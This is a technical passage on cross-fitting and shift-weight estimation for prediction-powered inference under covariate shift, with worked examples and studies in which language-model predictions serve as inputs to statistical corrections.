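Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues conclude from this argument that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased at every sample size, whatever algorithm produces the fits, provided the weights are known, the samples are independent and the variances are finite on average. The K models do not have to be independent of each other, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not its terms are related. With five folds, for example, any two models share three-quarters of their training data.

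The argument breaks down when observation j helped to train the model. Given the fitted function, Y_j is no longer a fresh draw from the outcomes of people with covariates X_j. If the model interpolates its training data, Y_j equals f̂(X_j), so it is fixed once f̂ and X_j are known.

### When the interval is valid

Even if an estimate is unbiased, its confidence interval is reliable only if the estimate is also close to normally distributed and the variance formula is right. That formula treats the n weighted residuals as independent, but each observation used to evaluate one model is also used to train the others.

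The link between folds becomes harmless if all K fits settle down to the same function as the sample grows. Call this function f*, and let Δ_k = f̂_k − f* be the amount by which the fit for fold k still differs from it. Compare the cross-fitted estimate with the estimate that would result from using f* throughout. The difference is

θ̂_CF − θ̂(f*) = Σ_k (n_k/n) (A_k − C_k),

where A_k is the average of Δ_k(Z_i) over the target sample minus its expected value E_Q[Δ_k(Z)], and C_k is the average of w(X_j)Δ_k(X_j) over the held-out fold minus its expected value E_P[w(X)Δ_k(X)]. These two expected values are equal, because weighting by w turns a source average into a target average. They cancel, and so the model's average error, which biased the plug-in estimate, drops out.

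The remaining terms, A_k and C_k, are noise that averages to zero given the training data. The variance of A_k is at most E_Q[Δ_k(Z)²]/N, and that of C_k is at most E_P[w(X)²Δ_k(X)²]/n_k. The standard error of the whole estimate is of order 1/√n (or 1/√N, if the target sample is smaller), and the fitting noise is that size multiplied by the typical size of Δ_k. The fitting noise therefore becomes negligible next to the standard error if Δ_k goes to zero, however slowly.

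In the two-group example, a fit trained on 800 people typically differs from its limit by about 0.01 for group A and 0.04 for group B. This adds noise of at most about 0.0014 to the pooled estimate, or 8% of a standard error. Because the variances of independent errors add, the estimate's true spread grows by only about 0.3%.

Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches 95% if the fits converge to some fixed function f*. Precisely, the average of (1 + w(X)²)(f̂_k(X) − f*(X))² over the source population has to go to zero for each fold. Unusually for work on flexible learners, the theorem does not require f* to be the true regression μ, sets no minimum speed of convergence, and lets the source and target samples grow at any relative rate. In large samples, the estimate behaves as if the analyst had known f* from the start, so the error from fitting is negligible.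 A limit far from μ widens the interval but does not stop its coverage from approaching 95%.

The theorem has two smaller conditions. Both parts of the variance at f* must be positive and finite, and small changes to the model must cause only small changes in the target predictions. The second condition holds automatically when the shift weights are bounded. If the weights are unbounded, it is enough for the fits to stay within a fixed distance of f*, which an analyst can arrange by clipping extreme predictions.

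A learner that picks the best-fitting member of a fixed family, such as a straight-line recalibration of a language model's predictions, usually meets the main condition. It converges to the family's best approximation of μ, even if the family does not contain μ. A rule that copies the outcome of the nearest training case does not meet the condition. However large the source sample, its prediction for a given person remains 0 or 1, depending on which case is closest. The cross-fitted estimate is still exactly unbiased with this rule, but the theorem does not guarantee the interval's coverage.

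This depends on the two expected values cancelling, which requires the true weights. With estimated weights, the speed of convergence does matter.

### One split or several

The simplest way to keep fitting and correcting apart is to split the source sample once, fit the model on one half and compute the correction on the other. This leaves only n/2 labels for the correction, so the labelled part of the variance doubles and the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.41. In the two-group example, the standard error rises from 0.0184 to 0.026, giving an interval from about 0.70 to 0.80. Training on 80% of the sample would give a better model but leave only 200 labels for the correction, with a standard error of 0.041.

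Cross-fitting avoids this problem by rotating the roles. Every observation contributes one residual to the correction, so the labelled part of the variance is based on all n observations, and each model still trains on most of the sample. The idea is older than its use with machine learning. Ahrens and colleagues trace sample splitting in statistics to the late 1970s and 1980s. They also describe a 1995 economics method by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger, which fitted an instrumental-variables model on one half of the data and estimated the effect on the other. Angrist and Krueger did not rotate the halves but mentioned the possibility in their conclusion.

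A single split has the advantage that only one model evaluates the held-out half. The analyst can treat that model as fixed, so the interval does not require the fitted models to stabilise as the sample grows, provided the weighted residuals have no extreme values. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (Fava, 2026) gives both versions for a different target, the share of people whose treatment effect falls below a given value. Its single-split interval is valid at every sample size for data from a randomised trial, but it can be wider than necessary. Its cross-fitted interval uses the whole sample for both steps and has more statistical power, but it is valid only in large samples and under further, mild conditions. The single-split guarantee comes from an inequality for distribution functions, so it does not carry over to an interval for an average built from a normal approximation.

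### The income study

Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues tested cross-fitted models on the same cash-transfer trial they used for the fixed and tuned predictions of Claude Opus 4.6. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew labelled records equal to 10% of each arm and target records equal to 90%, independently and with replacement. This gave them roughly 270 to 300 labels, depending on the outcome, with about a third from people who received the $1,000 payments. They fitted the models in ten folds, which they formed separately in the treated and control arms.

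The richest version had three kinds of input: the language model's predictions after five worked examples, participants' answers to the survey before payments began, and quantities the language model produced from those answers, such as the probability that a household was short of cash. Five learners, including ridge regression and boosted trees, used these inputs. Stacking then took a weighted average of the five, with weights chosen to minimise the estimated variance.

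| Predictions used in the correction | Average fall in variance against labels alone | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's predictions, unchanged | 19.6% | 95.0% |
| Predictions recalibrated on the labels | 21.7% | 94.8% |
| Predictions and survey answers | 24.4% | 94.8% |
| Predictions with worked examples, and survey answers | 26.8% | 94.7% |
| As above, with further AI-generated inputs | 27.6% | 94.7% |

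With the richest inputs, the variance fell by 15.3% to 45.6% across the fourteen outcomes. Without a model, matching the average reduction of 27.6% would take about 38% more labels. Differences between rows in the table do not isolate the value of each input, because the learners and participants sometimes changed too.

Among the individual learners, a poor fit reduced precision but left coverage nearly unchanged. With the richest inputs, plain least squares and a monotone fit had variances that were on average 5.3% and 11.7% higher, respectively, than using no model. Coverage was still at least 92% for every learner and every way of combining them, in every case reported. With 500 repetitions, the observed coverage of an interval with true coverage of 95% will usually be between 93% and 97%, and a few cases among many will fall a little lower by chance.

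Coverage does not depend on a good fit, so an analyst can fit the model to make the estimate precise, even if the model predicts poorly. When there are many more target than source observations, this means minimising the variance of the weighted residuals w(X)(Y − f(X)). For a linear model, this is ordinary least squares after multiplying both the outcome and the inputs by the weight. In the income study, the choice of fitting criterion made almost no difference. Minimising prediction error reduced the estimate's variance by 25.1% on average, compared with 24.5% for minimising the variance of the weighted residuals and 24.9% for minimising the estimate's full variance.

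The experiment tested only the fitting step. The labelled and target records came from the same arm of the same trial, so there was no covariate shift and every weight within an arm was 1. The results of the three fitting criteria might differ more than they did here under a strong shift, with large weights on rare cases.

The held-out residuals also show, without extra computation, how well each model predicts cases outside its training data, which helps in planning how many labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives a rule of thumb for estimating a mean without shift and with a large unlabelled sample. The share of labels saved is roughly the R² of the predictions, which is the fraction of the outcome's variance that they explain. An R² of 0.5 therefore roughly halves the number of labels required.

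### How many folds

With K folds, each model trains on (K − 1)/K of the source sample, which is half for K = 2, 80% for K = 5 and 90% for K = 10. More folds give better-trained models and slightly smaller residuals, but take longer to compute. In the large-sample theory for a fixed number of folds, every K gives the same limiting distribution, so the theory does not help in choosing K.

Velez (2024), in *Debiased Machine Learning with Many Cross-Fitting Folds*, studied cross-fitting when the number of folds, K, grows with the sample size. For a class of learners whose errors have a simple large-sample form, a larger K reduces the remaining bias and the mean squared error, but each additional fold helps less than the one before.

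In the same analysis, Velez shows that using many folds can do harm, depending on how the folds are combined. An analyst can compute a complete estimate in each fold and average the K answers, or pool the terms from all the folds and compute the estimate once. The two methods give the same number for a target average with known weights, but they differ when the target is a ratio of two averages, such as the effect of a treatment on the people who take it only if offered it. A ratio computed from a few observations is biased, and averaging many such ratios does not remove the bias. When K grows in proportion to √n, this bias can remain as large as the standard error, so averaging the fold estimates can invalidate the interval, while pooling the terms first keeps it valid.

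Ahrens and colleagues find that K = 5 or 10 folds works well in many settings. They suggest choosing a round number that the available computing power allows, and using more folds when the sample is very small. In a study of hospital admissions with a few hundred people in each comparison, they used 15.

### Repeating the random split

The folds are random, so two analysts with the same data and learner can get different estimates. In the hospital study, Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a first admission raised patients' own medical spending. For one group of 176 treated and 228 untreated people, five random splits gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486. This range is about 30% of a standard error, which is too small to change the conclusion but large enough to show in a published table.

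They recommend repeating the whole procedure S times with new random folds and reporting the median. Let θ̂^(s) and SE^(s) be the estimate and standard error from repetition s, and let θ̂_med be the median of the S estimates. The standard error to report is

SE_med = √( median over s of [ (SE^(s))² + (θ̂^(s) − θ̂_med)² ] ).

The added squared term raises the standard error when the splits disagree. In the hospital example, the median estimate was $3,280 with a standard error of $942, close to the standard error from any single split. Repeating the split does not add data, so dividing the standard error by √S would be wrong.

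The mean of the S estimates is an alternative to the median, and Ahrens and colleagues know of no formal argument for preferring either in finite samples. The median is less affected by one unusual split. When the weights are known, each estimate is exactly unbiased, so their mean is too, but their median may not be. Using either one also removes the temptation to report the split with the most favorable result.

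Large differences between splits are a warning sign. They can come from extreme outcomes, poor overlap or a learner that is sensitive to small changes in its training data. Such sensitivity can make the interval invalid, because the interval relies on the fits stabilizing as the sample grows.

### Tuning and prompts inside the folds

The held-out fold counts as fresh only if none of its outcomes influenced the model it evaluates. The analyst must therefore make every decision that uses outcomes separately for each fold, using only that fold's training data. These decisions include the size of a penalty, the choice of covariates, when to stop training, and which learner to use. In the income study, a second round of cross-validation inside each set of training folds selected the ridge regression penalty from 33 candidate values.

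The same applies to language models. Ahrens and colleagues revisited a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on Amazon's online task market, MTurk. They adapted a language model to the text of 258,352 job advertisements, repeating the adaptation in each round of cross-fitting, separately for the outcome model and the pay model. With three folds and five repeated splits, this required thirty rounds of training. Adapting the language model once on all the advertisements would have taken far less computation, but the held-out cases would then have influenced the model.

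Prompts are easier to overlook because writing one does not feel like fitting. If an analyst tries twenty prompts on the whole labelled sample and keeps the one with the smallest error, every label has influenced the choice. To avoid this, the analyst can compare the prompts within each set of training folds, even if the choices differ between folds, or develop the prompt on a separate batch of labels that is never used in the correction. In the income study, the researchers excluded participants who served as worked examples in a prompt from the analysis that used it. But they chose which AI-generated inputs to use for each outcome before the resampling began, so the reported coverage does not include any effect of that choice.

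Some choices, such as stacking weights, do little harm even when they use all the labels. The weights depend on the outcomes that enter the correction, so the combined estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but the effect is negligible in large samples for the same reason as with the estimated multiplier λ. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues prove that the interval remains valid in large samples if the weights converge, and that picking the single learner with the smallest estimated variance from a fixed list is also safe when one learner is clearly best. Neither result covers weeks of rewriting prompts against the full labelled sample, where the list of candidates has no fixed length and each new candidate depends on the labels.

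### Whether to split the target sample as well

The algorithm above splits only the source sample into folds, and every model predicts for all N target observations. This is valid because the fitting uses no target data. Given the training data, the target observations are still independent draws from Q, so splitting them would gain nothing.

Some designs do use target covariates in fitting. An analyst who wants the smallest possible total variance has to consider how widely the predictions vary over the target population, and may measure this on the target sample. The fitted model would then be unusually flat on those particular target observations, and the target part of the reported variance would be too small. The remedy is to divide the target sample into K folds as well, J_1 to J_K, and to fit f̂_k without either I_k or J_k. With equal folds, the estimate becomes

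θ̂ = (1/K) Σ_k [ (1/|J_k|) Σ_{i in J_k} f̂_k(Z_i) + (1/|I_k|) Σ_{j in I_k} w(X_j)(Y_j − f̂_k(X_j)) ],

where |I_k| and |J_k| are the numbers of observations in the folds. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues show that it has the same exact unbiasedness and, under the same conditions on the fits, the same valid intervals.

Only the target part of the variance estimate changes. Each target observation now has a single prediction, from the model fitted without it, so the target part is the sample variance of those N predictions divided by N, with no averaging across models first. An analyst with a separate batch of target covariates can use it for fitting and leave the main target sample unsplit.

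Estimating the shift weights also uses the target covariates.

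## Estimating the shift weights

A survey design or a trial protocol can supply the shift weights exactly. Neither exists for New York and Raleigh, so the analyst has to estimate the weights from the two samples. The estimation requires no outcome data, because the weights depend only on covariates, which both samples record.

It is usually better to estimate the density ratio directly, by training a classifier or minimising a least-squares criterion, than to estimate the two densities and divide the target density by the source density. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, warn that the division magnifies estimation errors. For example, if a type of case makes up 0.2% of the source population and the analyst estimates 0.1%, the density is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the weight is twice what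 it should be.

### Odds from a classifier

Put both samples in one file, mark source units 0 and target units 1, and train a classifier to predict the mark from the covariates. Let s(x) be the probability that a unit in this file with covariates x comes from the target. If p and q are the source and target densities, the file holds N q(x) target units for every n p(x) source units at x. The odds are therefore

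s(x)/(1 − s(x)) = N q(x)/(n p(x)) = (N/n) w(x),

and solving for the weight gives

w(x) = (n/N) × s(x)/(1 − s(x)).

In the two-group example, with n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the file has 800 source and 5,000 target people from group A. Their probability of coming from the target is 5,000/5,800 = 0.862, the odds are 6.25, and multiplying by n/N = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.625. Group B has 200 source and 5,000 target people, so its probability is 0.962, its odds are 25 and its weight is 2.5. An analyst who forgets the factor n/N gets weights ten times too large, which makes the correction −0.5 and the estimate 0.30.

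Hines and Miles (2025), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, avoid the factor n/N by weighting the training observations so that the two samples have equal total weight. The odds then equal the shift weight. Some software balances the classes this way by default, and applying n/N to its output would make the weights ten times too small when N = 10n.

Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, note that logistic regression or any well-calibrated classifier will work. Calibration means that among units given a probability of 0.96, about 96% come from the target. A classifier can rank units well without being calibrated, and small errors in a probability matter here. A probability of 0.97 for group B would give odds of 32 and a weight of 3.2, while 0.95 would give a weight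 of 1.9.

A common way to calibrate the classifier is to fit a simple function that maps its scores to better probabilities. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve with two parameters. Isotonic calibration uses a non-decreasing step function, and *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) applies it to treatment probabilities before inverting them. A step function can correct more kinds of error, but its top step may contain only a few source units, and if it contains none, the estimated odds are infinite. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes a tension between flexibility and stability in small samples.

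*Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, calibrating the fitted treatment probabilities does not change the large-sample distribution of the cross-fitted estimate. One condition is that calibration must not increase the error of these probabilities by more than a fixed factor. Any benefit is therefore limited to smaller samples, which the theorem does not cover.

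### Fitting the weights by least squares

An analyst can also fit the weights without a classifier. For any candidate function v, define

L(v) = E_P[v(X)²] − 2E_Q[v(Z)].

The true weight w minimises L. To see why, recall that weighting by w turns a source average into a target average, so E_Q[v(Z)] = E_P[w(X)v(X)]. Substituting this and completing the square gives

L(v) = E_P[v(X)² − 2w(X)v(X)]

= E_P[(v(X) − w(X))²] − E_P[w(X)²].

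The last term does not depend on v, and the term before it is zero when v = w and positive otherwise.

L is defined without w, so the analyst can estimate it for any candidate v as the average of v(X_j)² over the source sample minus twice the average of v(Z_i) over the target sample, usually with a penalty added. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues call this Riesz regression. With m(Z, v) in place of v(Z), the analyst can use the same criterion to estimate the Riesz representer of a treatment effect or another linear target without first deriving its formula. For the plain target average, the criterion was introduced in 2009 as least-squares importance fitting.

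In the two-group example, L(w) = −1.5625, while giving everyone a weight of 1 yields L = 1 − 2 = −1. The difference of 0.5625 is the mean squared error of the constant weight. With a free value for each group and no penalty, the minimiser is each group's target share divided by its source share, which is also what the classifier gives. The two methods give different weights when there are too many covariate values to estimate each one freely.

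Suppose v is a linear combination of features b_1(x), b_2(x) and so on, such as age, income and their product. Without a penalty, the minimiser satisfies, for every feature,

(1/n) Σ v(X_j) b(X_j) = (1/N) Σ b(Z_i).

The weighted source sample then has the same average age, income and product of the two as the target sample. With a lasso penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient, these averages may differ between the samples by up to the penalty level. This balance is useful even when v approximates w poorly. If the model's error μ − f is a linear combination of the features, balancing the features also balances the error, and the correction removes it.

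Balance can also be achieved without individual target records, which privacy rules often make unavailable. Sheng and colleagues study entropy balancing, which keeps the weights positive and as even as possible while matching published target averages. The weighted average of outcomes converges to the true mean outcome in the target population if either the outcome regression or the logarithm of the shift weight is linear in the matched features. A short list of published averages can easily omit an important interaction, in which case both conditions may fail.

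### How the choice of loss treats large weights

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities. Hines and Miles show that cross-entropy on balanced samples and the least-squares criterion belong to one family of losses, which differ in how much they emphasise errors at different weights. An error at weight t gets an emphasis of 1 under least squares and 1/(t(1 + t)) under cross-entropy. The cross-entropy emphasis is about 0.98 at group A's weight of 0.625, 0.11 at group B's weight of 2.5, and 0.001 at a weight of 30.

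Least squares targets E_P[(v − w)²], the weight error used in the theory of the corrected estimate. But a few large weights can dominate this error, and a flexible learner may overfit them. Hines and Miles suggest that this may explain why least squares did worse in their simulations. They trained learners on 2,000 observations with a binary treatment and 20 covariates, then used the fitted weights to estimate the average outcome if everyone were treated. For boosted trees, the median absolute gap between this estimate and the one from the true weights, over 100 data sets, was 0.244 with least squares and 0.121 with the cross-entropy member of the family. For neural networks, the gaps were 0.078 and 0.039. The true average was 1.

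In another of their experiments, 95% of the true weights lay between 0.82 and 1.21, and the choice of loss had no clear effect. They recommend cross-entropy, or a related loss that discounts large weights more steeply, when overfitting to large weights is a concern. Their estimates were plain weighted averages of outcomes. A corrected estimate with a reasonable outcome model is less sensitive to errors in the weights, because the weights multiply residuals instead of outcomes.

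### Cross-fitting the weights

When the weights are estimated, each fold needs an outcome model f̂_k and a weight function v̂_k, both fitted without the source observations in fold k. The fold estimate is the same as before, except that v̂_k(X_j) replaces w(X_j) in the correction.

The table lists the data source for each piece of Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues' version. It also includes a classifier as the alternative way to fit the weights.

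| Piece | Source sample | Target sample |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model f̂_k | Covariates and outcomes outside fold k | None |
| Weight v̂_k from a classifier | Covariates outside fold k, marked 0 | All covariates, marked 1 |
| Weight v̂_k from least squares | Covariates outside fold k, for the average of v² | All covariates, for the average of v |
| Plug-in part of the estimate | None | All covariates |
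| Correction | Covariates and outcomes in fold k | None |

Every v̂_k depends on the whole target sample, but the estimate evaluates v̂_k only at held-out source observations. At the target observations it evaluates only f̂_k, which was fitted without target data. No function is therefore evaluated on an observation used to fit it, so the target sample does not need to be split.

Some methods split the target sample anyway. Kato and colleagues halve both samples, and Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, divide every sample into folds and train each classifier without the held-out part of either sample. Splitting the target also gives an out-of-sample estimate of L, since both of its averages can be computed on observations that were not used to fit the weights. This estimate is the natural criterion for choosing a penalty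 or comparing learners.

The factor n/N in the classifier formula must use the sample sizes of the training data. With five folds and an undivided target sample, each classifier is trained on 800 source and 10,000 target units, so the factor is 0.08. Using the full-sample ratio of 0.1 would make every weight 25% too large. Calibration should also be done within the training folds, ideally on observations that were not used to fit the classifier.

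If a separate data set contains covariates from both populations, the analyst can use it to fit the weights. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) lists accurate weight estimation from external covariate data as one way to satisfy its conditions for valid intervals.

The variance formula for known weights, with v̂_k in place of w, is valid in large samples if the two fitted functions are accurate enough. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues cap the weights in this formula, but not in the point estimate, so that a few extreme fitted weights cannot distort the variance estimate. The cap grows slowly with the sample size.

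### Clipping and normalising

Many analysts do cap the weights in the estimate itself. This is called clipping, and it trades variance for bias. For a fixed weight function v, the bias of the corrected estimate is

E_P[(v(X) − w(X))(μ(X) − f(X))],

because weighting the model's error by v instead of w changes its average by that amount. Suppose the analyst caps the weights at 2 in the two-group example. Group B's weight is then 0.5 too small, the model overpredicts by 0.1 there, and group B is a fifth of the source, so the bias is 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.01. The estimate converges to 0.76.

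The cap lowers the standard error from 0.0184 to 0.0151 by shrinking the weights on the noisiest residuals. The root mean squared error also falls slightly, from 0.0184 to 0.0181, but the bias is now two-thirds of a standard error and coverage drops to about 90%. A cap chosen to minimise root mean squared error is therefore not necessarily a good cap for a confidence interval. If the model were right about group B, the same cap would cause no bias.

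Estimated weights are often capped unintentionally. For example, limiting a classifier's probabilities to at most 0.999 limits the odds to 999. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, point out that the standard ratio estimators typically search only among functions below some fixed bound. This is harmless if the true weights are also below that bound.

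Normalising deals with a different problem. The true weights average exactly 1 over the source population, but in any one sample they average a little more or less, and fitted weights may be off systematically. Survey statisticians distinguish two forms of a weighted average. The Horvitz–Thompson form divides the weighted sum by n, and the Hájek form divides it by the sum of the weights. The Hájek correction is

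Σ v(X_j)(Y_j − f(X_j)) / Σ v(X_j).

The Hájek correction is exact for constant errors. If the model overpredicts by 0.1 for everyone, the Hájek correction is −0.1 on average whatever the weights sum to, while the Horvitz–Thompson correction also varies with that sum. The Hájek form is a ratio, so it has a small bias, but this bias shrinks like 1/n and is negligible next to a standard error that shrinks like 1/√n.

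| Weights in the two-group example | Estimate converges to | Standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.750 | 0.0184 | 95% |
| True weights, normalised | 0.750 | 0.0182 | 95% |
| Capped at 2 | 0.760 | 0.0151 | 90% |
| Capped at 2, then normalised | 0.756 | 0.0166 | 94% |

Normalising the weights after clipping recovers nearly half of the lost correction here, but this depends on where the model errs. Normalising raises group A's weight from 0.625 to 0.694, which would add bias if the model were wrong about group A.

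The gain from normalising is small when a decent model has made the residuals small. It is much larger for the plain weighted average of outcomes, where the standard error is 0.0217 in the Horvitz–Thompson form and 0.0191 in the Hájek form. If the survey had coded "no" as 1 and "yes" as 2, as many do, the Horvitz–Thompson standard error would nearly double to 0.0399, while the Hájek one would stay the same. In *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, Herren and Hahn (2023) call the version with true weights "perverse" because its variance grows without limit as the outcomes move away from zero.

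### Simulations and a minimum-wage study

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues published their method in Biometrika in June 2026. In their 1,620 simulated experiments, described earlier, they estimated the correction's weights by Riesz regression with a lasso penalty, using the six covariates and their squares and products as features. The correction helped briefly trained networks most, and with it the error after 100 passes over the data was nearly as low as after 500.

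The experiments shifted the mean of each covariate by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so they provide little evidence about large weights. The main text reports average absolute bias and root mean squared error for these experiments. Lower bias should help coverage, but the experiments do not show how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

Their application concerns American counties whose minimum wage was above the federal level in 2004. These treated counties are the target, and the untreated counties are the source. The outcome model predicts the change in log teen employment from each county's population, average pay, teen employment and region. The researchers compared directly fitted weights with weights from the classifier method, which models whether a county was treated. The table shows plain logistic regression and the best direct fit, a lasso with interactions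 between region and the other covariates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Year of outcome | Out-of-sample loss, logistic regression | Out-of-sample loss, direct lasso | Estimated effect, logistic regression | Estimated effect, direct lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | −3.077 | −3.527 | −0.024 (0.020) | −0.024 (0.020) |
| 2005 | −2.883 | −3.439 | −0.047 (0.021) | −0.043 (0.021) |
| 2006 | −3.064 | −3.483 | −0.053 (0.020) | −0.051 (0.020) |
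| 2007 | −5.538 | −6.014 | −0.067 (0.023) | −0.065 (0.025) |

The direct lasso had the lowest loss in every year. Differences in L are differences in mean squared weight error, so its weights had an error roughly 0.4 to 0.6 lower than the other methods' weights. The estimates and standard errors barely changed with the choice of method. Ignoring the covariates gave estimates of −0.040 in 2004 and −0.131 in 2007, so adjusting for them mattered much more than which method fitted the weights.

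The losses do not establish that direct fitting is better in general. The comparison uses the same squared loss that the direct method minimises, which gives it an advantage over a classifier trained on cross-entropy. Direct fits with random forests and neural networks also had worse losses than plain logistic regression in most years. One penalised logistic regression had a loss of only −1.324 in 2007, not much better than the −1 of constant weights, yet its estimate of −0.068 was in line with the others, probably because the outcome model had already done most of the adjustment. The true effect is unknown, so this agreement does not show that the intervals are right.

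### Estimated against known labelling probabilities

Datta and Polson (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, simulated labelling that depends on a covariate. In the larger of their designs, 1%, 2% or 5% of a population of 10,000 had labels. They estimated each unit's labelling probability by logistic regression and used the inverses as weights in a Hájek-form correction. Over 200 repetitions, the corrected intervals had coverage of 93%, 95.5% and 95% respectively, compared with 41%, 19% and 0.5% for intervals from the unweighted labelled average.

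They report that results with estimated probabilities closely match those with known probabilities, though their tables show only the estimated case. The test was easy because the labelling probability followed a logistic curve in the covariate and the fitted model had the same form, which left little to estimate. The result does not carry over to a boosted classifier with fifty covariates. Their variance formula treats the estimated probabilities as fixed, and they suggest a bootstrap that refits the probabilities for analysts who want to include the uncertainty from estimating them.

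### When estimated weights are more precise than known ones

In one classical setting, estimating the weights reduces variance even when the true weights are known. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, showed that weighting by the inverse of a nonparametric estimate of the treatment probability gives an efficient estimate, meaning one with the lowest possible large-sample variance, while weighting by the inverse of the true probability does not. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (2023) traces this apparent paradox back to work by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin in the 1980s.

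The two-group example shows the mechanism. Suppose the analyst uses no outcome model, and the source sample happens to contain 820 people from group A and 180 from group B instead of 800 and 200. Suppose also that the outcome rates in the sample are exactly 0.9 and 0.6. With the known weights, group A counts for 0.82 × 0.625 = 0.5125 and group B for 0.18 × 2.5 = 0.45, so the estimate is

0.5125 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.731.

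Weights estimated from the actual counts are 0.5/0.82 = 0.610 and 0.5/0.18 = 2.778. Each group then has a total weight of exactly 0.5, and the estimate is 0.75. The estimated weights correct for the group proportions in the sample at hand, while the known weights are right only on average over all possible samples. The standard error falls from 0.0217 with the known weights to 0.0182 with the estimated ones. Normalising the known weights lowers it only to 0.0191, because this fixes the total weight but not each group's share.

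The figure of 0.0182 is also the standard error of the corrected estimate with known weights and the true outcome rates. This is no coincidence. In a version of the problem where T is 1 for units with a recorded outcome and p(X) is the probability of recording it, a unit contributes TY/p(X) to the estimate when p is known. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2002), in an addendum with an expanded proof, show that estimating p adds the term −μ(X)(T − p(X))/p(X). The sum of the two is

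μ(X) + T(Y − μ(X))/p(X),

which is a prediction from the true outcome regression plus a weighted residual. Estimating the weights flexibly has the same effect in large samples as adding the best possible outcome model.

Estimated weights therefore have an advantage mainly when the estimate uses no outcome model. A good outcome model already removes the noise from the group counts, so estimated weights can improve little. The cancellation still occurs with cross-fitting in large samples with many observations in each group, because a surplus of group A in one fold's held-out data is also a surplus in the training data of the other folds, and the two effects offset each other when the folds are averaged.

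The gain also requires weights that can adapt to the sample. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) explains that the exact cancellation comes from estimating a separate probability in every group, and that a parametric formula may lose it. But estimating separate probabilities for many small groups also adds variance. Herren and Hahn calculated exact variances for a finite number of groups and found that using the true probabilities can give lower variance when average outcomes are close to zero. Known probabilities can also show which groups the analyst may merge. If two groups have the same probability and the same outcomes, treating them separately only adds variance, and the loss grows with every irrelevant division. Merging groups whose outcomes differ, however, can reduce precision.

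These results concern variance and assume that the estimated weights converge quickly enough for their bias not to matter. Weights from a classifier with many covariates may not converge that quickly. An analyst who knows the true weights can use them to keep the estimate exactly unbiased, and can recover the precision by cross-fitting an outcome model.

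## How accurate the two fitted functions must be

If the shift weights are known, the corrected estimate is unbiased whatever outcome regression it uses. Estimating the weights introduces a bias equal to the average of the error in the weights times the error in the outcome regression. The interval keeps its coverage only if this bias is small relative to the standard error.

### The bias left by two imperfect functions

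Take any fixed model f and any fixed weight function v. Cross-fitting lets us treat fitted functions as fixed, because the estimate evaluates them only on observations outside their training data. The corrected estimate has expected value

E_Q[f(Z)] + E_P[v(X)(Y − f(X))].

Y averages to μ(X) at given covariates, so the second term equals −E_P[v(X)(f(X) − μ(X))]. The true weight turns target averages into source averages, so the first term differs from θ by E_P[w(X)(f(X) − μ(X))]. Adding the two differences gives

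bias = −E_P[(v(X) − w(X))(f(X) − μ(X))].

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues derive the same formula for other linear targets, with the Riesz representer in place of w.

The two-group example can check the minus sign, which is easy to lose. Suppose a regularised classifier has pulled both weights a third of the way toward 1, so that group A has weight 0.75 instead of 0.625 and group B has 2.0 instead of 2.5. The model still predicts 0.9 and 0.7. Group A adds no bias because the model is right about it. Group B is a fifth of the source, its weight is 0.5 too small and its prediction is 0.1 too high, so the formula gives −0.2 × (−0.5) × 0.1 = 0.01. In the direct calculation, the plug-in part converges to 0.80 and the correction to 0.2 × 2.0 × (−0.1) = −0.04. The total is 0.76, which is 0.01 above the true 0.75 because group B's weight is too small to fully correct the model's overprediction.

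With n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the standard error is 0.0155, the bias is 0.65 standard errors, and coverage is about 90%. If both samples are ten times larger and the errors in the two fitted functions stay the same, the standard error falls to 0.0049, the bias is two standard errors, and coverage drops to about 47%. Normalising the weights would not help, because they already average 1 over the source.

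The formula also explains double robustness. If v = w, the bias is zero for every f. If f = μ, the bias is zero for every v. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the plug-in part is 0.75 and the residuals average zero in each group, so any weights give a correction of zero. The estimate therefore converges to the truth if either fitted function converges to its true counterpart and the other converges to a finite limit. Even then, the bias can be several times the standard error at every finite sample size.

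A simple limit on the bias uses the root-mean-square error of each function over the source population, written ‖v − w‖ and ‖f − μ‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|bias| ≤ ‖v − w‖ × ‖f − μ‖.

In the example, the weight error is 0.25 and the regression error is 0.045, so the limit is 0.0112, just above the actual bias of 0.01. The limit can also be much larger than the bias. If the model overpredicted by 0.1 in both groups, the regression error would be 0.1 and the limit 0.025, but the bias would be zero, because the weights are too large for group A and too small for group B, and the two contributions cancel.

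### First-order and second-order errors

The plug-in estimate and the plain average of reweighted outcomes each rely on one fitted function. Their biases are

plug-in: E_P[w(X)(f(X) − μ(X))]

reweighted outcomes: E_P[(v(X) − w(X))μ(X)].

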